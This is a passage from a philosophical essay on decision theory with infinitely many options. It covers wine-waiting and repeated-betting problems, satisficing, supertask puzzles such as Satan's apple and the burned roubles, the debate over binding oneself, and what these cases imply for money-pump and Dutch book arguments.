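Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day, including the first, that the owner loses the bottle. The expected value of planning to drink on day n is then the wine's value that day multiplied by 0.99ⁿ, the chance that the owner still has it. The table gives these expected values for three kinds of wine.

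| Day | Chance of still having the bottle | Wine worth 1 − 1/(n + 1) | Wine worth n | Wine worth 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 9 | 0.914 | 0.822 | 8.22 | 468 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.822 | 9.04 | 926 |
| 99 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 36.60 | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.362 | 36.60 | 4.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 26.80 | 2.2 × 10⁵⁹ |

Waiting another day is worthwhile if the next day's wine is more than 1/0.99 times as good as today's, an improvement of more than 1/99, or about 1 per cent. The wine with a ceiling improves by 1/(n(n + 2)) after day n. This is 1/80 after day 8 and exactly 1/99 after day 9, so days 9 and 10 tie for best. The wine worth n improves by 1/n, which reaches 1/99 after day 99, so days 99 and 100 tie for best. The last wine doubles in value every day, so waiting is always worthwhile and there is no best day.

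There can therefore be a best day to stop waiting even when the payoff has no ceiling. The value of the wine worth n has no upper limit, but its daily improvement eventually becomes too small to justify the risk of losing the bottle. An owner who plans to wait until day 99 still has a 63 per cent chance of losing it first.

With a ceiling and a constant risk, there is always a best day. The expected value of waiting until day n is at most the ceiling multiplied by 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so only finitely many days can be better than day 1. But if the risk also shrinks, there may again be no best day. For the wine with a ceiling, each delay is an improvement if the chance of losing the wine between day n and day n + 1 is always below 1/(n + 1)².

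Comparing today with tomorrow is enough to find the best day in the first two cases, because once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes conditions under which this one-step comparison gives the best stopping time. The comparison works for such problems if there is a deadline. Without a deadline, further conditions are needed to ensure that problems with later and later deadlines approximate the original. When the wine's value has a ceiling and the bottle is at risk, any deadline after day 10 leaves the best plan unchanged. If the bottle is safe, the owner would always wait for the deadline. As the deadline moves later, the value of this plan approaches 1, but the plan approaches never drinking the wine, which is worth 0.

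The trust in the example is like the wine that doubles daily, though it grows far more slowly. Even with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything, its expected value grows by nearly 4 per cent a year. The trustees have a best year to spend the money only if the growth slows, the risk rises or extra money starts to do less good. At least one of these seems likely in practice, but compound growth doesn't guarantee it.

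### Staking everything again and again

A gambler has $1 and may bet everything on a fair coin as many times as they like. Heads triples the money and tails loses it all. Each bet multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by 1.5, so someone who values every dollar equally always prefers one more bet to stopping.

| Bets planned | Chance of winning them all | Money after winning them all | Expected value |
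|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $3 | $1.50 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $243 | $7.59 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $59,049 | $57.67 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | $3,486,784,401 | $3,325.26 |

A gambler who never stops will lose everything with probability 1, because the coin will eventually land tails. The expected value of stopping after n bets grows without limit as n increases, but the expected value of never stopping is zero. The gambler should refuse the current bet if they are sure they will accept every later one, since they would go on to lose any winnings, but should accept it if they expect to stop after the next win. The owner of the wine ran into the same circularity in predicting their own later choices.

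Now suppose the gambler's utility can't exceed M, and set the utility of ruin at 0. With wealth w, the expected utility of one more bet is

½ × u(3w) + ½ × 0

Since u(3w) is at most M, the bet's expected utility is at most M/2. If the gambler's present wealth already has a utility of at least M/2, betting again doesn't increase expected utility. Planning a series of bets doesn't change this, because any plan that begins with a bet has at least an even chance of ending in ruin.

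The gambler also can't keep betting below this level forever, because a bet is worth taking only if winning would more than double their utility, and a few doublings will take it past M/2. For example, suppose x dollars have utility x/(x + 1,000), so that $1,000 has half the maximum utility. A bet is then favourable only while the gambler has less than about $333. If they start with $1, they have a 63 in 64 chance of going broke and a 1 in 64 chance of winning six times and stopping with $729.

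So a gambler with a maximum utility will stop by the time they reach half of it, and many will stop sooner. A gambler with the logarithmic utility function used earlier has no maximum but stops even sooner. They are indifferent to the first bet if they have $1 and refuse it if they have more. They could accept another bet if the prize were larger, as they did with the devil's tickets, but someone who has reached half of a maximum utility would refuse whatever the prize.

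The ceiling on utility gives a reason to stop betting, but not a reason to open the safe bottle of wine. Every bet carries the same risk of losing everything, so as the possible gain shrinks, the risk eventually outweighs it. Waiting to open the safe bottle loses nothing, so even the smallest gain is a reason to wait.

### What to do when no option is best

The safe bottle therefore remains a problem for agents with and without bounded utility, and the rule "choose the best option" doesn't help. Muñoz illustrates this in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation* with a dial that can take any setting from 0 to 1. Either extreme brings disaster, and higher settings are better in between. Since there is no best setting, the rule gives no reason even to avoid the two disasters. Likewise, it gives no reason to drink the wine at some point rather than never.

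Someone deciding when to drink the wine could choose once among infinitely many dates, or choose every morning, without end, whether to drink it or wait. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, find that dominance and maximising principles conflict with other plausible principles in both cases. But a rule that works well for choosing a date may work badly when applied to the daily choice.

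One alternative is to choose something good enough. Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for this in 1956. The philosopher Michael Slote defended the idea in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), arguing that a rational person may sometimes settle for less than the best available. On this view, the owner might decide that any wine worth at least 100 is good enough and drink it on day 100.

But satisficing doesn't ensure that the owner ever drinks the wine. In *Infinity in ethics* (2001), an earlier version of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vallentyne considers an agent who can produce n units of value on day n or postpone. If producing 100 units is good enough, then so is postponing, because the agent can produce even more later. This is true every day, so satisficing allows the agent to postpone for ever and produce nothing.

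Vallentyne solves this by applying the standard to whole strategies. Any plan to drink the wine on day 100 or later is then good enough, but the plan never to drink it is not. As in Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of vague goals, a person can go wrong over a whole period without going wrong on any one day. Vallentyne notes that whether an action is permissible then also depends on the results of following a rule, which some people who judge actions by their consequences will not accept.

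Arntzenius and colleagues reject such requirements on whole sequences, because people make decisions one at a time. If each of a person's decisions is rational, they think decision theory gives no further grounds for criticising that person. A standard for whole sequences would also give the person no motive to act differently at any moment.

This objection is less damaging if we take the owner's expectations into account. An owner who expects to drink the wine next month may be rational to wait today. But if they have expected this every month for a thousand years, they have good evidence that they will never drink it, so they should open the bottle now. Some individual decisions to wait are therefore irrational, even without a rule for whole sequences. The objection is harder to answer when the owner has no such evidence and is reasonable each time to be confident that they will stop waiting.

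Another approach is to rank the options without requiring anyone to choose a particular one. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God offers someone any finite lifespan they name. If their utility increases with length of life but has an upper limit, they can follow the vague guideline of picking a large number. For the wine whose value has a ceiling, day 99 comes within 1 per cent of the limit and day 999 within 0.1 per cent, so an owner who chooses either gives up little.

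When the wine is worth n on day n, every day is far worse than some later day. Day 1,000 is ten times as good as day 100, but only a thousandth as good as day 1,000,000. Any cut-off for what counts as a large number would be arbitrary, so Arntzenius and colleagues propose saying only which choices are more rational than others, not which are rational. Drinking on day 2 is better than drinking on day 1, day 3 is better than day 2, and so on, and never drinking the wine is worse than drinking it on any day.

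This ranking is correct, but the owner still has to pick a day. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical fable that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. Nobody thinks a real donkey would starve rather than go to one of them. The comparison shows that a person can act without a reason for choosing one option over every other. It is imperfect, though, because the bales are equally good, while the owner of the wine can always name a better day than the one they pick.

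A third response is that every choice is irrational, because the owner could have chosen something better. Slote's book also discusses dilemmas of this kind, and *The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 online essay, uses similar cases to argue that perfect rationality can't exist. One might reply that a perfectly rational agent would stop at an arbitrary number. The essay's sequel, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, objects that an agent who stopped at a utility of 999 would then count as perfectly rational, although choosing 999 over a million would clearly be a mistake if those were the only two options.

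This is a good objection to calling every stopping point perfect, but it doesn't show that every stopping point is irrational. Unlike someone choosing between 999 and a million, the owner of the wine has no best option. If drinking on day 1,000,000 and never drinking are both irrational, the owner still needs to know that never drinking is far worse. Ranking the options shows this, and calling them both irrational adds little.

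A debate about God raises the same question. The philosopher William Rowe argued that an all-powerful, all-knowing being who could always create a better world could not be unsurpassably good, because whatever world it chose, a better choice was available. Zimmerman (2018), in *Ever Better Situations and the Failure of Expression Principles*, replies that Rowe's argument assumes an agent's goodness must show perfectly in the goodness of what it chooses. He argues that such principles fail for anyone who can face an infinite range of options. If he is right, a choice of wine that could have been better need not reveal a defect in the person who makes it.

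Suppose the owner accepts all this and picks day 1,000. When that day comes, day 1,001 will still be better, so the argument for waiting will be just as strong. An owner who can bind themselves, perhaps by arranging for a friend to open the bottle, will at least get to drink it. Arntzenius and colleagues think that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected. Even an owner who can bind themselves must choose a date for opening the wine, and every date is worse than the one after it.

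## Burned banknotes and Satan's apple: infinitely many trades in an hour

An owner who never opens the wine has no last day to count the loss. But if offers come faster and faster, an agent can answer infinitely many in an hour and then see what is left. Philosophers call such a series a supertask.

In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), Barrett and Arntzenius imagined an infinite stack of dollar bills with serial numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an agent who starts with no money. At the nth offer, the agent can either take one bill from the top of the stack, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills and then return the lowest-numbered bill they hold, which the bank destroys. The first choice is between $1 and $3, and the second is between $1 and $7. The offers come after half a minute, three-quarters of a minute, seven-eighths of a minute and so on.

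An agent who always takes the larger sum has $3, then $10, then $25, and the total keeps growing. But the agent returns bill 1 at the first offer, bill 2 at the second, and so on, and has returned every bill by the end of the minute. An agent who always takes a single bill never returns any and ends up with the whole stack, so making the smallest possible profit on each transaction works out infinitely better than making the largest.

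The agent could take the larger sum a million times and then switch to single bills without harm, since it would lose only a million bills. It loses everything only if it takes the larger sum infinitely often. It then eventually returns every bill, because each bill has only finitely many below it.

### Nine more roubles each time

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a simpler version, in which Donald Trump pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for the right to receive infinitely many offers of free money. At 12:00 the bank offers him rouble notes 1 to 10 if he burns note 1. At 12:30 it offers him the next ten notes if he burns the lowest-numbered note he holds. The third offer comes at 12:45, and the intervals keep halving as 1:00 approaches. Donald accepts every offer, and his pile grows by nine notes each time, but at 1:00 he has none.

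Now suppose he burned the highest-numbered note of each ten instead.

| Offer | Time | Notes received | Notes held afterwards | Burned under the bank's rule | Burned under the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00 | 1–10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 12:30 | 11–20 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 12:45 | 21–30 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 12:52:30 | 31–40 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| n | | 10n − 9 to 10n | 9n | n | 10n |

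The pile is the same size after each offer under both rules. But under the second rule Donald burns only the notes whose numbers are multiples of ten, so at 1:00 he still has infinitely many notes (1 to 9, 11 to 19 and so on). If he instead burned note 6 first, then note 7, then note 8 and so on, he would finish with exactly five notes. His running total would again be 9, 18, 27 and 36, so he needs to know what happens to each note, not just the total after each offer, to work out how much he will have at 1:00.

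Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald makes the same mistake here as in Purgatory. If he accepts infinitely many later offers, he will end up with nothing whether or not he takes the first ten notes. If he accepts only N offers in total, he keeps 9N roubles. He therefore has no best number of offers to accept, just as the owner of the wine had no best day to drink it.

### Does the pile have to be empty?

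Myron Pulier and Mark Machina each replied to Barrett and Arntzenius in 2000. According to abstracts listed on PhilArchive, Pulier calls the puzzle's mathematics incorrect, and Machina attributes the paradox to the indeterminacy of a setting that fits infinitely many periods into a minute. Machina constructs one version in which the agent's wealth never changes and another in which nobody makes any decisions. If the same paradox arises without decisions, it may tell us little about rational choice.

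Garcia-Fronti (2008), in *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle*, takes Pulier to mean that the infinite sum of the agent's gains is not well defined. That is true of the roubles, since adding nine for ever gives no finite total, but we can work out the result without that sum. Arntzenius and Barrett (2002), in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling*, replied that both critics had misunderstood how the puzzle works. As Garcia-Fronti reports the reply, one can follow each bill from the bank to the agent and back. Every bill returns to the bank before the minute is over, so the agent is left with none.

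According to Garcia-Fronti, Machina objects that the story doesn't settle what is true at the end. This objection is harder to answer, because the bank's instructions cover only the times before 1:00, and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1962 that the state of the world after a supertask need not follow from its states during the supertask. Garcia-Fronti uses Benacerraf's point against both critics, but here it seems to help Machina. We can answer him by adding the modest assumption, which Garcia-Fronti also discusses, that objects move along continuous paths. Then a note that is ash at 12:59 doesn't become a note again at 1:00, and no new notes appear from nowhere, so the pile must be empty.

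The assumption requires each note to have its own history. Garcia-Fronti suggests that in a world governed by quantum mechanics, where one could not follow each note, only the number of notes would matter, and the agent might finish with infinitely many.

Doubts about infinite wealth don't resolve the puzzle either. Garcia-Fronti reports that the 2002 paper includes a version in which each additional bill is worth less to the agent than the last, and the whole stack has a finite value. An agent who always takes the larger sum still ends up with nothing. However, Arntzenius and Barrett accept that their puzzle needs an infinite sequence of decisions.

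Gwiazda (2012), in *A Proof of the Impossibility of Completing Infinitely Many Tasks*, argues that no one could finish such a sequence. He reasons that to finish a set of tasks one at a time, the number remaining has to reach zero, and it can reach zero only from one. But someone with infinitely many tasks still has infinitely many after each step, so they never have exactly one left. If Gwiazda is right, there is no final pile to compare. He concludes that the agent should take the larger sum, because totals of 3, 10, 25 and so on are always ahead of totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

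A defender of supertasks will deny that the number of tasks remaining must at some point be one. Gwiazda replies that this denial assumes what the defender needs to prove. His own premise seems to have the same problem, because no series without a last task could satisfy it. The next puzzle does not depend on this dispute, since in one version the agent makes only one choice.

### Satan's apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, though she can still eat what she took. There is no penalty for taking finitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues, who devised the case, say only that she cares most about staying in the Garden and then about eating as much apple as possible. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and piece n is worth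 2⁻ⁿ to Eve, while expulsion reduces her utility by 10.

| Pieces Eve takes | Value of the apple | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first three | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| The first ten | 0.99902 | 0 | 0.99902 |
| All the even-numbered pieces | 0.33333 | −10 | −9.66667 |
| All except the first | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |
| All | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many of the other pieces, taking piece 1 as well gains her 0.5 and carries no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, and taking piece 1 still gains her 0.5. So taking piece 1 dominates refusing it. The same reasoning applies to piece 2, where the gain is 0.25, and to every other piece. Eve takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if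 she had refused them all.

Her preferences are transitive because she ranks outcomes by the number each one has. She also can't have misjudged a probability, since nothing depends on chance.

### Why a ceiling on utility doesn't help Eve

Eve's utility is also bounded, since no set of pieces is worth more than 1 or less than −10. A ceiling on utility would have protected Bill Gates from Ivan's coin bets, where each larger prize was less likely. Eve's choices involve no shrinking chances, and each piece is worth only half as much as the one before.

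The convergence theorem that protects the bounded bettor requires both a bound and that, however the coin lands, the bettor's total after finitely many bets converges to the total for the whole series. Bill met the second condition because his total settled at −$1. Eve doesn't meet it, because her total approaches 1 as she takes more pieces, but taking them all gives her −9. She incurs the penalty only if she takes infinitely many pieces, and no finite number brings her closer to it than any other.

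The problem remains even with a smaller penalty. If the penalty for expulsion were only 0.1, taking every piece would be worth 0.9, less than the 0.9375 she could get from the first four. For any penalty above zero, some finite number of pieces is better than all of them. Taking every piece leaves her worse off than taking none only if the penalty is above 1.

If God instead expelled Eve for taking a million pieces or more, taking a piece would no longer dominate refusing it, because she would lose 10 by taking one more if she was going to take exactly 999,999 others. Similarly, the transitive man with the pain device had to reach a losing step before his total could fall below zero. Any finite series that ends in a loss must include a losing step, but Eve's series is infinite, and she can lose without ever reaching one.

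Arntzenius and colleagues describe another infinite series of offers in which no payoff is large. God will choose one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel gives each planet the same infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. Satan offers him a bet on every planet. On bet n, Gabriel loses $2 if God chooses planet n and otherwise wins 1/2ⁿ dollars. Each bet looks excellent to him. But God must choose some planet, so Gabriel loses $2 on one bet, and his winnings on the others total less than $1. A bound on utility doesn't prevent this loss, because Gabriel's probabilities violate countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a countable list of exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true.

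### Taking the pieces all at once

In the synchronic version, Eve chooses a complete set of pieces in one decision. Satan's argument then fails because no set of pieces is best, which is also why Ivan's case for taking every coin bet fails. Any finite set would be better with another piece, and any infinite set is worse than taking nothing.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require an agent to choose dominant options in infinite cases. If it did, Eve would have to take every piece, but it would be absurd to require this when she could do better by taking none.

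Eve has to decide which pieces to take. Since her utility has a ceiling, she can follow the guideline of picking a large number. Meacham suggests a slightly more exact rule for such cases, which permits any choice whose utility is within a tiny margin of the ceiling. If the margin were a millionth of a unit, taking the first twenty pieces would be enough. The ceiling limits what Eve gives up by stopping early, although it can't stop Satan's argument.

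### Taking the pieces one after another

In the diachronic version, Satan offers the pieces in order, at shorter and shorter intervals, and Eve has answered every offer by the end of an hour. What she should do depends partly on whether she can bind herself. If she can bind herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others, she is in much the same position as in the synchronic version, with many excellent plans but no best one.

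Binding has to be very reliable to work. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with pointing out that even tiny independent chances of failure would ruin Eve. Suppose she resolves to refuse every remaining piece but has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one by accident. Her chance of refusing all of the next ten million pieces is about 37 per cent, and for the next hundred million it is about 0.005 per cent. Her chance of refusing all the rest is zero. The same is true after every lapse, so with probability 1 she takes infinitely many pieces and has to leave.

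Eve would be safe if her lapses became rare quickly enough. If the chance of a lapse started at one in ten million and halved with each piece, the expected number of lapses in the whole series would be two in ten million. She would also almost certainly be fine if she faced a single risk for the whole series, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a locked gate keeping Satan away was faulty. But ordinary willpower probably doesn't become perfect with practice. A small risk of weakness at each offer is tolerable for a resolute agent in one of the finite money pumps, but not for Eve, because she faces infinitely many offers.

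If she can't bind herself, she has to consider how taking this piece would affect her later choices. If she thinks that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse, because taking it would give her −9 and refusing it would give her 0. This reasoning also requires a very robust causal connection, because independent lapses would again make her take infinitely many pieces.

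In the remaining case, Eve is certain at every offer that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. She can then treat the later choices as fixed, so Satan's dominance argument succeeds. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she will have to leave the Garden.

If the owner of the wine expected to wait for ever, they should have drunk it at once, so they had a reason to doubt each delay. Eve has no similar reason to refuse a piece of the apple. Even if she expects to take every later piece, taking this one is still better, because refusing it alone won't keep her in the Garden. Taking every piece is therefore a stable pattern, in which each choice is the best response to the others. It is the only stable pattern, because refusing a piece is never the best response, whatever she does with the other pieces.

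An ordinary plan to stop helps her no more than it helped the owner of the wine. After a million pieces, the next one will still be worth something, although the pieces of a real apple would by then be far smaller than an atom.

### Fred's prize

Arntzenius and colleagues contrast Eve with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions. He wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. They think Fred may have made a mistake if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" and this would have made him more likely to do so. If he lacked that ability, or formed the intention and was unlucky, none of his decisions was irrational.

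An intention can help Fred because he gains nothing by breaking it, whereas Eve gets a little more apple each time she breaks hers. Random lapses also affect them differently, getting Eve expelled but making Fred rich. If he meant to say "0" for ever but had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of saying "1" each time, he would win with probability 1.

### An infinite line of advisers

To make their verdict on Eve easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with infinitely many advisers, who care only about her and each decide about one piece. They sit in separate cubicles and decide at the same time, so adviser 37 knows that his choice can't affect anyone else's. Whatever the others choose, Eve does better if he takes piece 37. The same is true for every other adviser, so they take the whole apple and get her expelled, although none of them made a bad decision about his own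 piece.

Unlike the advisers, who know nothing of each other's choices, Eve can remember her earlier ones. But her memory doesn't help much, because at each choice she has taken only finitely many pieces, and taking one more would never get her expelled.

A more important difference is that a person's choices usually influence what they do later, whereas an adviser can't influence the people in the other cubicles. People form habits, and they treat one lapse as permission for another. The verdict that Eve must take every piece applies only if she is certain that her choices will have no such influence. That makes the verdict less shocking, but also less relevant to anyone who could make later refusals more likely by refusing now.

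The advisers' case also divides two schools of decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory by what one should expect on learning that the agent had done it. If adviser 37 thinks the other advisers reason as he does, his refusal would be evidence that they refuse too. An evidential decision theorist counts this as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues do not, because they are causal decision theorists.

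### Meacham's objection to the excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's expulsion on her inability to bind herself, and they don't regard that inability as a failure of rationality. Binding was already well known to help people who, like Ulysses, expect temptation to distort their values, but Eve needs it even though her values stay the same throughout.

Meacham calls the general rule behind this defence the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of decision-making if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three authors confirmed to him that they held this position. By binding, Meacham means having extra options that lead directly to the results of a plan. Extra willpower wouldn't be enough, because an agent who always follows standard decision theory could not use it to carry out a plan that the theory requires them to abandon.

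The principle would affect other disputes, such as the one over Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box if she predicts that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. You may take that box alone or together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change whether the million is there. Evidential decision theorists take only the first box and generally end up richer, which they can use as an argument against causal decision theory.

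Causal theorists can answer with cases in which evidential theorists also do badly. In one by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, both boxes are transparent. Theorists of either kind would take both boxes once they could see the contents, so the predictor leaves the first box empty. Someone who would take only the first box whatever they saw would probably get a million.

Arntzenius describes a case in which the evidential theorist does worse than the causal one. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever she predicts, the evidential theorist backs the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. He can therefore expect to lose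 $7 over the ten games. The causal theorist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

Evidential theorists who could bind themselves would avoid both embarrassments. They would commit to taking one box before seeing the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictions. By the Binding Principle, neither case would then count against their theory. But binding doesn't always rescue causal theorists in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can influence it, so a causal theorist still takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars. The Binding Principle, which causal decision theorists proposed to defend their theory, would therefore strengthen a well-known argument against it.

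The power to bind oneself would help elsewhere. In a story that Meacham takes from Reed Richter, a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Death is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would go to. The more steps he takes towards one city, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, so he turns round. Nightfall is five hours away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert then. A causal decision theorist would wander back and forth for about four hours before heading for the nearer city. With the power to bind himself, he would pick a city at the start and arrive an hour later. Under the Binding Principle, the four wasted hours would not count against causal decision theory.

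The principle would also make it easier for a theory to recommend itself. Judged by causal expected utility, following causal decision theory is a bad policy in Eve's situation, much worse than a rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces. If Eve could bind herself, following the theory would be about as good as following that rule.

Meacham thinks we should reject the principle despite its usefulness. If Eve can bind herself, she has new options and so faces a different decision problem. A theory's success in that problem doesn't excuse its advice in the original one. He compares this with an older attempt to defend causal decision theory by supposing that agents can always let a random device choose for them. Such a device might be valuable, but so would omniscience, and nobody dismisses a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

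He allows that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could do better without binding, but some theories could. Under Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", an agent should do whatever their initial beliefs and values would have made them want to bind themselves to do. This takes no extra willpower or earlier promise, because the theory evaluates acts differently. On this theory, Eve may stop taking pieces.

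The theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to, as Meacham acknowledges in a footnote. This seems to be for the same reason that satisficing failed for the wine. Whatever piece Satan offers, some excellent finite plan includes it, so taking it is always permissible. Eve could follow the theory at every step and still take the whole apple. The planning theories of Bratman, McClennen and David Gauthier can require her to stop, but only if she has already decided where to stop.

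The cohesive theory also has awkward results. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The theory implies that she should go, because the best policy is to go and not drink, even though she doesn't expect to follow that policy. Standard decision theory implies that she should stay at home, which seems much wiser.

Meacham's point about changing the problem is persuasive. Anyone who defends the advice to Eve should defend it for her actual situation, without imagining that she has extra powers. They can argue that she would gain nothing by refusing a particular piece. By stipulation, refusing it won't help her refuse any other, so she would only have less apple. Gustafsson gave much the same reply to the resolute job candidate. People who evaluate each choice by what the agent can still achieve will find this reply convincing,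 while those who evaluate a theory by the outcome of following it will side with Meacham.

### Is there a loss that Eve could have avoided?

A later defence of causal decision theory doesn't rely on binding. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales assumes for the sake of argument that the theory recommends that Eve take every piece and that Meacham's criticism succeeds. He then considers pragmatic arguments, which criticise a theory for the losses it leads to. In such an argument, a sequence of choices is at fault because the agent could have foreseen and avoided ending up worse off than with some alternative. But every sequence open to Eve is worse than another one. If she takes ten pieces, for example, she would have done better to take eleven. Any sequence she chose would be at fault, so the argument can't single out the one that causal decision theory recommends.

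One might answer that only losses compared with the agent's starting point matter, so Eve would be irrational to finish at −9 but not at 0.99902. Bales thinks this gives the starting point too much importance, because knowingly passing up a gain also leaves an agent worse off than necessary.

He treats Martin Peterson's case differently. In it, a man called Jacob can keep accepting bets but will lose his stake with probability 1 if he never stops. If Jacob is certain that he will accept every later bet, then according to causal decision theory he should refuse the present one. If he isn't certain, he can't foresee the loss, and his chance of stopping in time may make the risk worthwhile. This defence would not work for Eve, who should take the present piece even if she is certain that she will take all the others.

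Bales is also prepared to limit the situations to which causal decision theory applies, which Arntzenius and colleagues would do only as a last resort. His defence seems to show that Eve isn't irrational merely because a better sequence exists. But it treats very unequal losses alike. Eve gives up less than a thousandth of a unit by stopping after ten pieces, while taking the whole apple leaves her almost ten units worse off than stopping there. A critic who considered the size of the loss could still object to a theory that leads her to take the whole apple.

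## Do the infinite cases discredit money-pump arguments?

Eve ends up nine units worse off although her preferences are transitive and she knows about every offer. If that loss doesn't count against her preferences, it is unclear why losing $20 to the dean should count against the job candidate's. A critic of money-pump arguments can put the problem like this:

1. If an agent's preferences lead it to pay knowingly for something it could have kept for free, those preferences are irrational.
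2. Some infinite series of offers lead agents who satisfy expected utility theory to do this.
3. Therefore, some agents who satisfy expected utility theory have irrational preferences.

Few people would accept this conclusion about Eve, whose preferences seem reasonable. But anyone who rejects it and accepts premise 2 must reject premise 1, which the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences also relies on. A defender of that argument can either deny premise 2 or limit premise 1 to finite cases and explain why.

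### From single bets to whole packages

Arntzenius and colleagues choose the limit. They think the best argument from Dutch books concerns an agent's judgements rather than its money. An agent that judges every bet in the book favourable is committed to judging the whole book favourable. But it can also work out that the book loses whatever happens, and these two judgements conflict.

This argument relies on the Bet Agglomeration Principle, under which someone who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. A bet is favourable in this sense only if accepting it raises the expected gain no matter which other bets in the package the agent accepts.

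The principle holds for finite packages. With three bets, taking the first is better than taking none, taking the first two is better than taking only the first, and taking all three is better still. By transitivity, taking all three is better than taking none, and the same reasoning works for three million bets. In an infinite package, each added bet is also an improvement, but no finite number of additions produces the whole package, so this reasoning doesn't show that taking the whole package is better than taking none.

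The same principle fails for sure gains in Satan's apple, where Eve gains from each piece whatever else she takes, but taking the whole apple leaves her worse off than taking none. Arntzenius and colleagues see no reason to trust the principle for infinitely many bets if it fails for infinitely many sure gains. They conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

This explains well why Ivan's bets don't show that Bill is inconsistent. It is less helpful in settling the dispute about money pumps, because the proof for finite packages assumes transitivity. An agent with cyclic preferences could accept every step of that proof and still deny that the package is better than nothing. The upfront pump doesn't need the package principle, because the candidate makes only one trade, and the objection is that they paid for a contract they already had. The failure of the package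 principle therefore removes one reason for believing premise 1 but doesn't refute the premise.

### Discontinuity at infinity

Some philosophers have drawn a closer comparison between Eve and an agent with cyclic preferences. They call the source of her trouble "discontinuity at infinity". It occurs when an infinite sequence of choices, each apparently backed by plausible principles, converges to a choice worth much less than the limit of the values of the choices in the sequence. For example, the plan to take the first n pieces converges to the plan to take them all, because each piece is included once n is large enough. Several of the earlier puzzles have the same structure.

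| Puzzle | Plan n | Value of plan n | Limit of these values | Value of the limit plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satan's apple | Take the first n pieces | 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | −9 |
| Wine with a ceiling | Drink on day n | 1 − 1/(n + 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Ivan's bets | Take the first n bets | 2 − 2⁻ⁿ | 2 | −1 |
| Burned roubles | Accept the first n offers | 9n | No finite limit | 0 |

With cyclic preferences, a chain of improvements returns to its starting point after a few steps, whereas Eve's chain returns only in the limit. Taking only the first piece is better than taking them all, taking the first two is better still, and so on. These plans converge to taking them all. Her preferences are still transitive because every plan in the chain has a higher utility than the one before.

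An exploiter can charge Eve for a series of trades that returns her to the contract she started with. Suppose she holds a contract to take every piece. For a fee of 1 unit, the exploiter replaces it with a contract to take only the first piece, which improves her position by 9.5. He then offers to add the other pieces one at a time, charging half of what each is worth to her. If she accepts every offer, by the end of the hour her contract covers the whole apple again and she has paid 1.25 units. The dean exploited the myopic candidate in the same way, using three trades.

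The pump works only because Eve's utility jumps at the limit. If a limit plan always had the utility that the plans before it approached, a chain of improvements could never lead back to its start. The starting plan would have to be at least as good as every later plan in the chain, which is impossible because the chain begins by improving on it.

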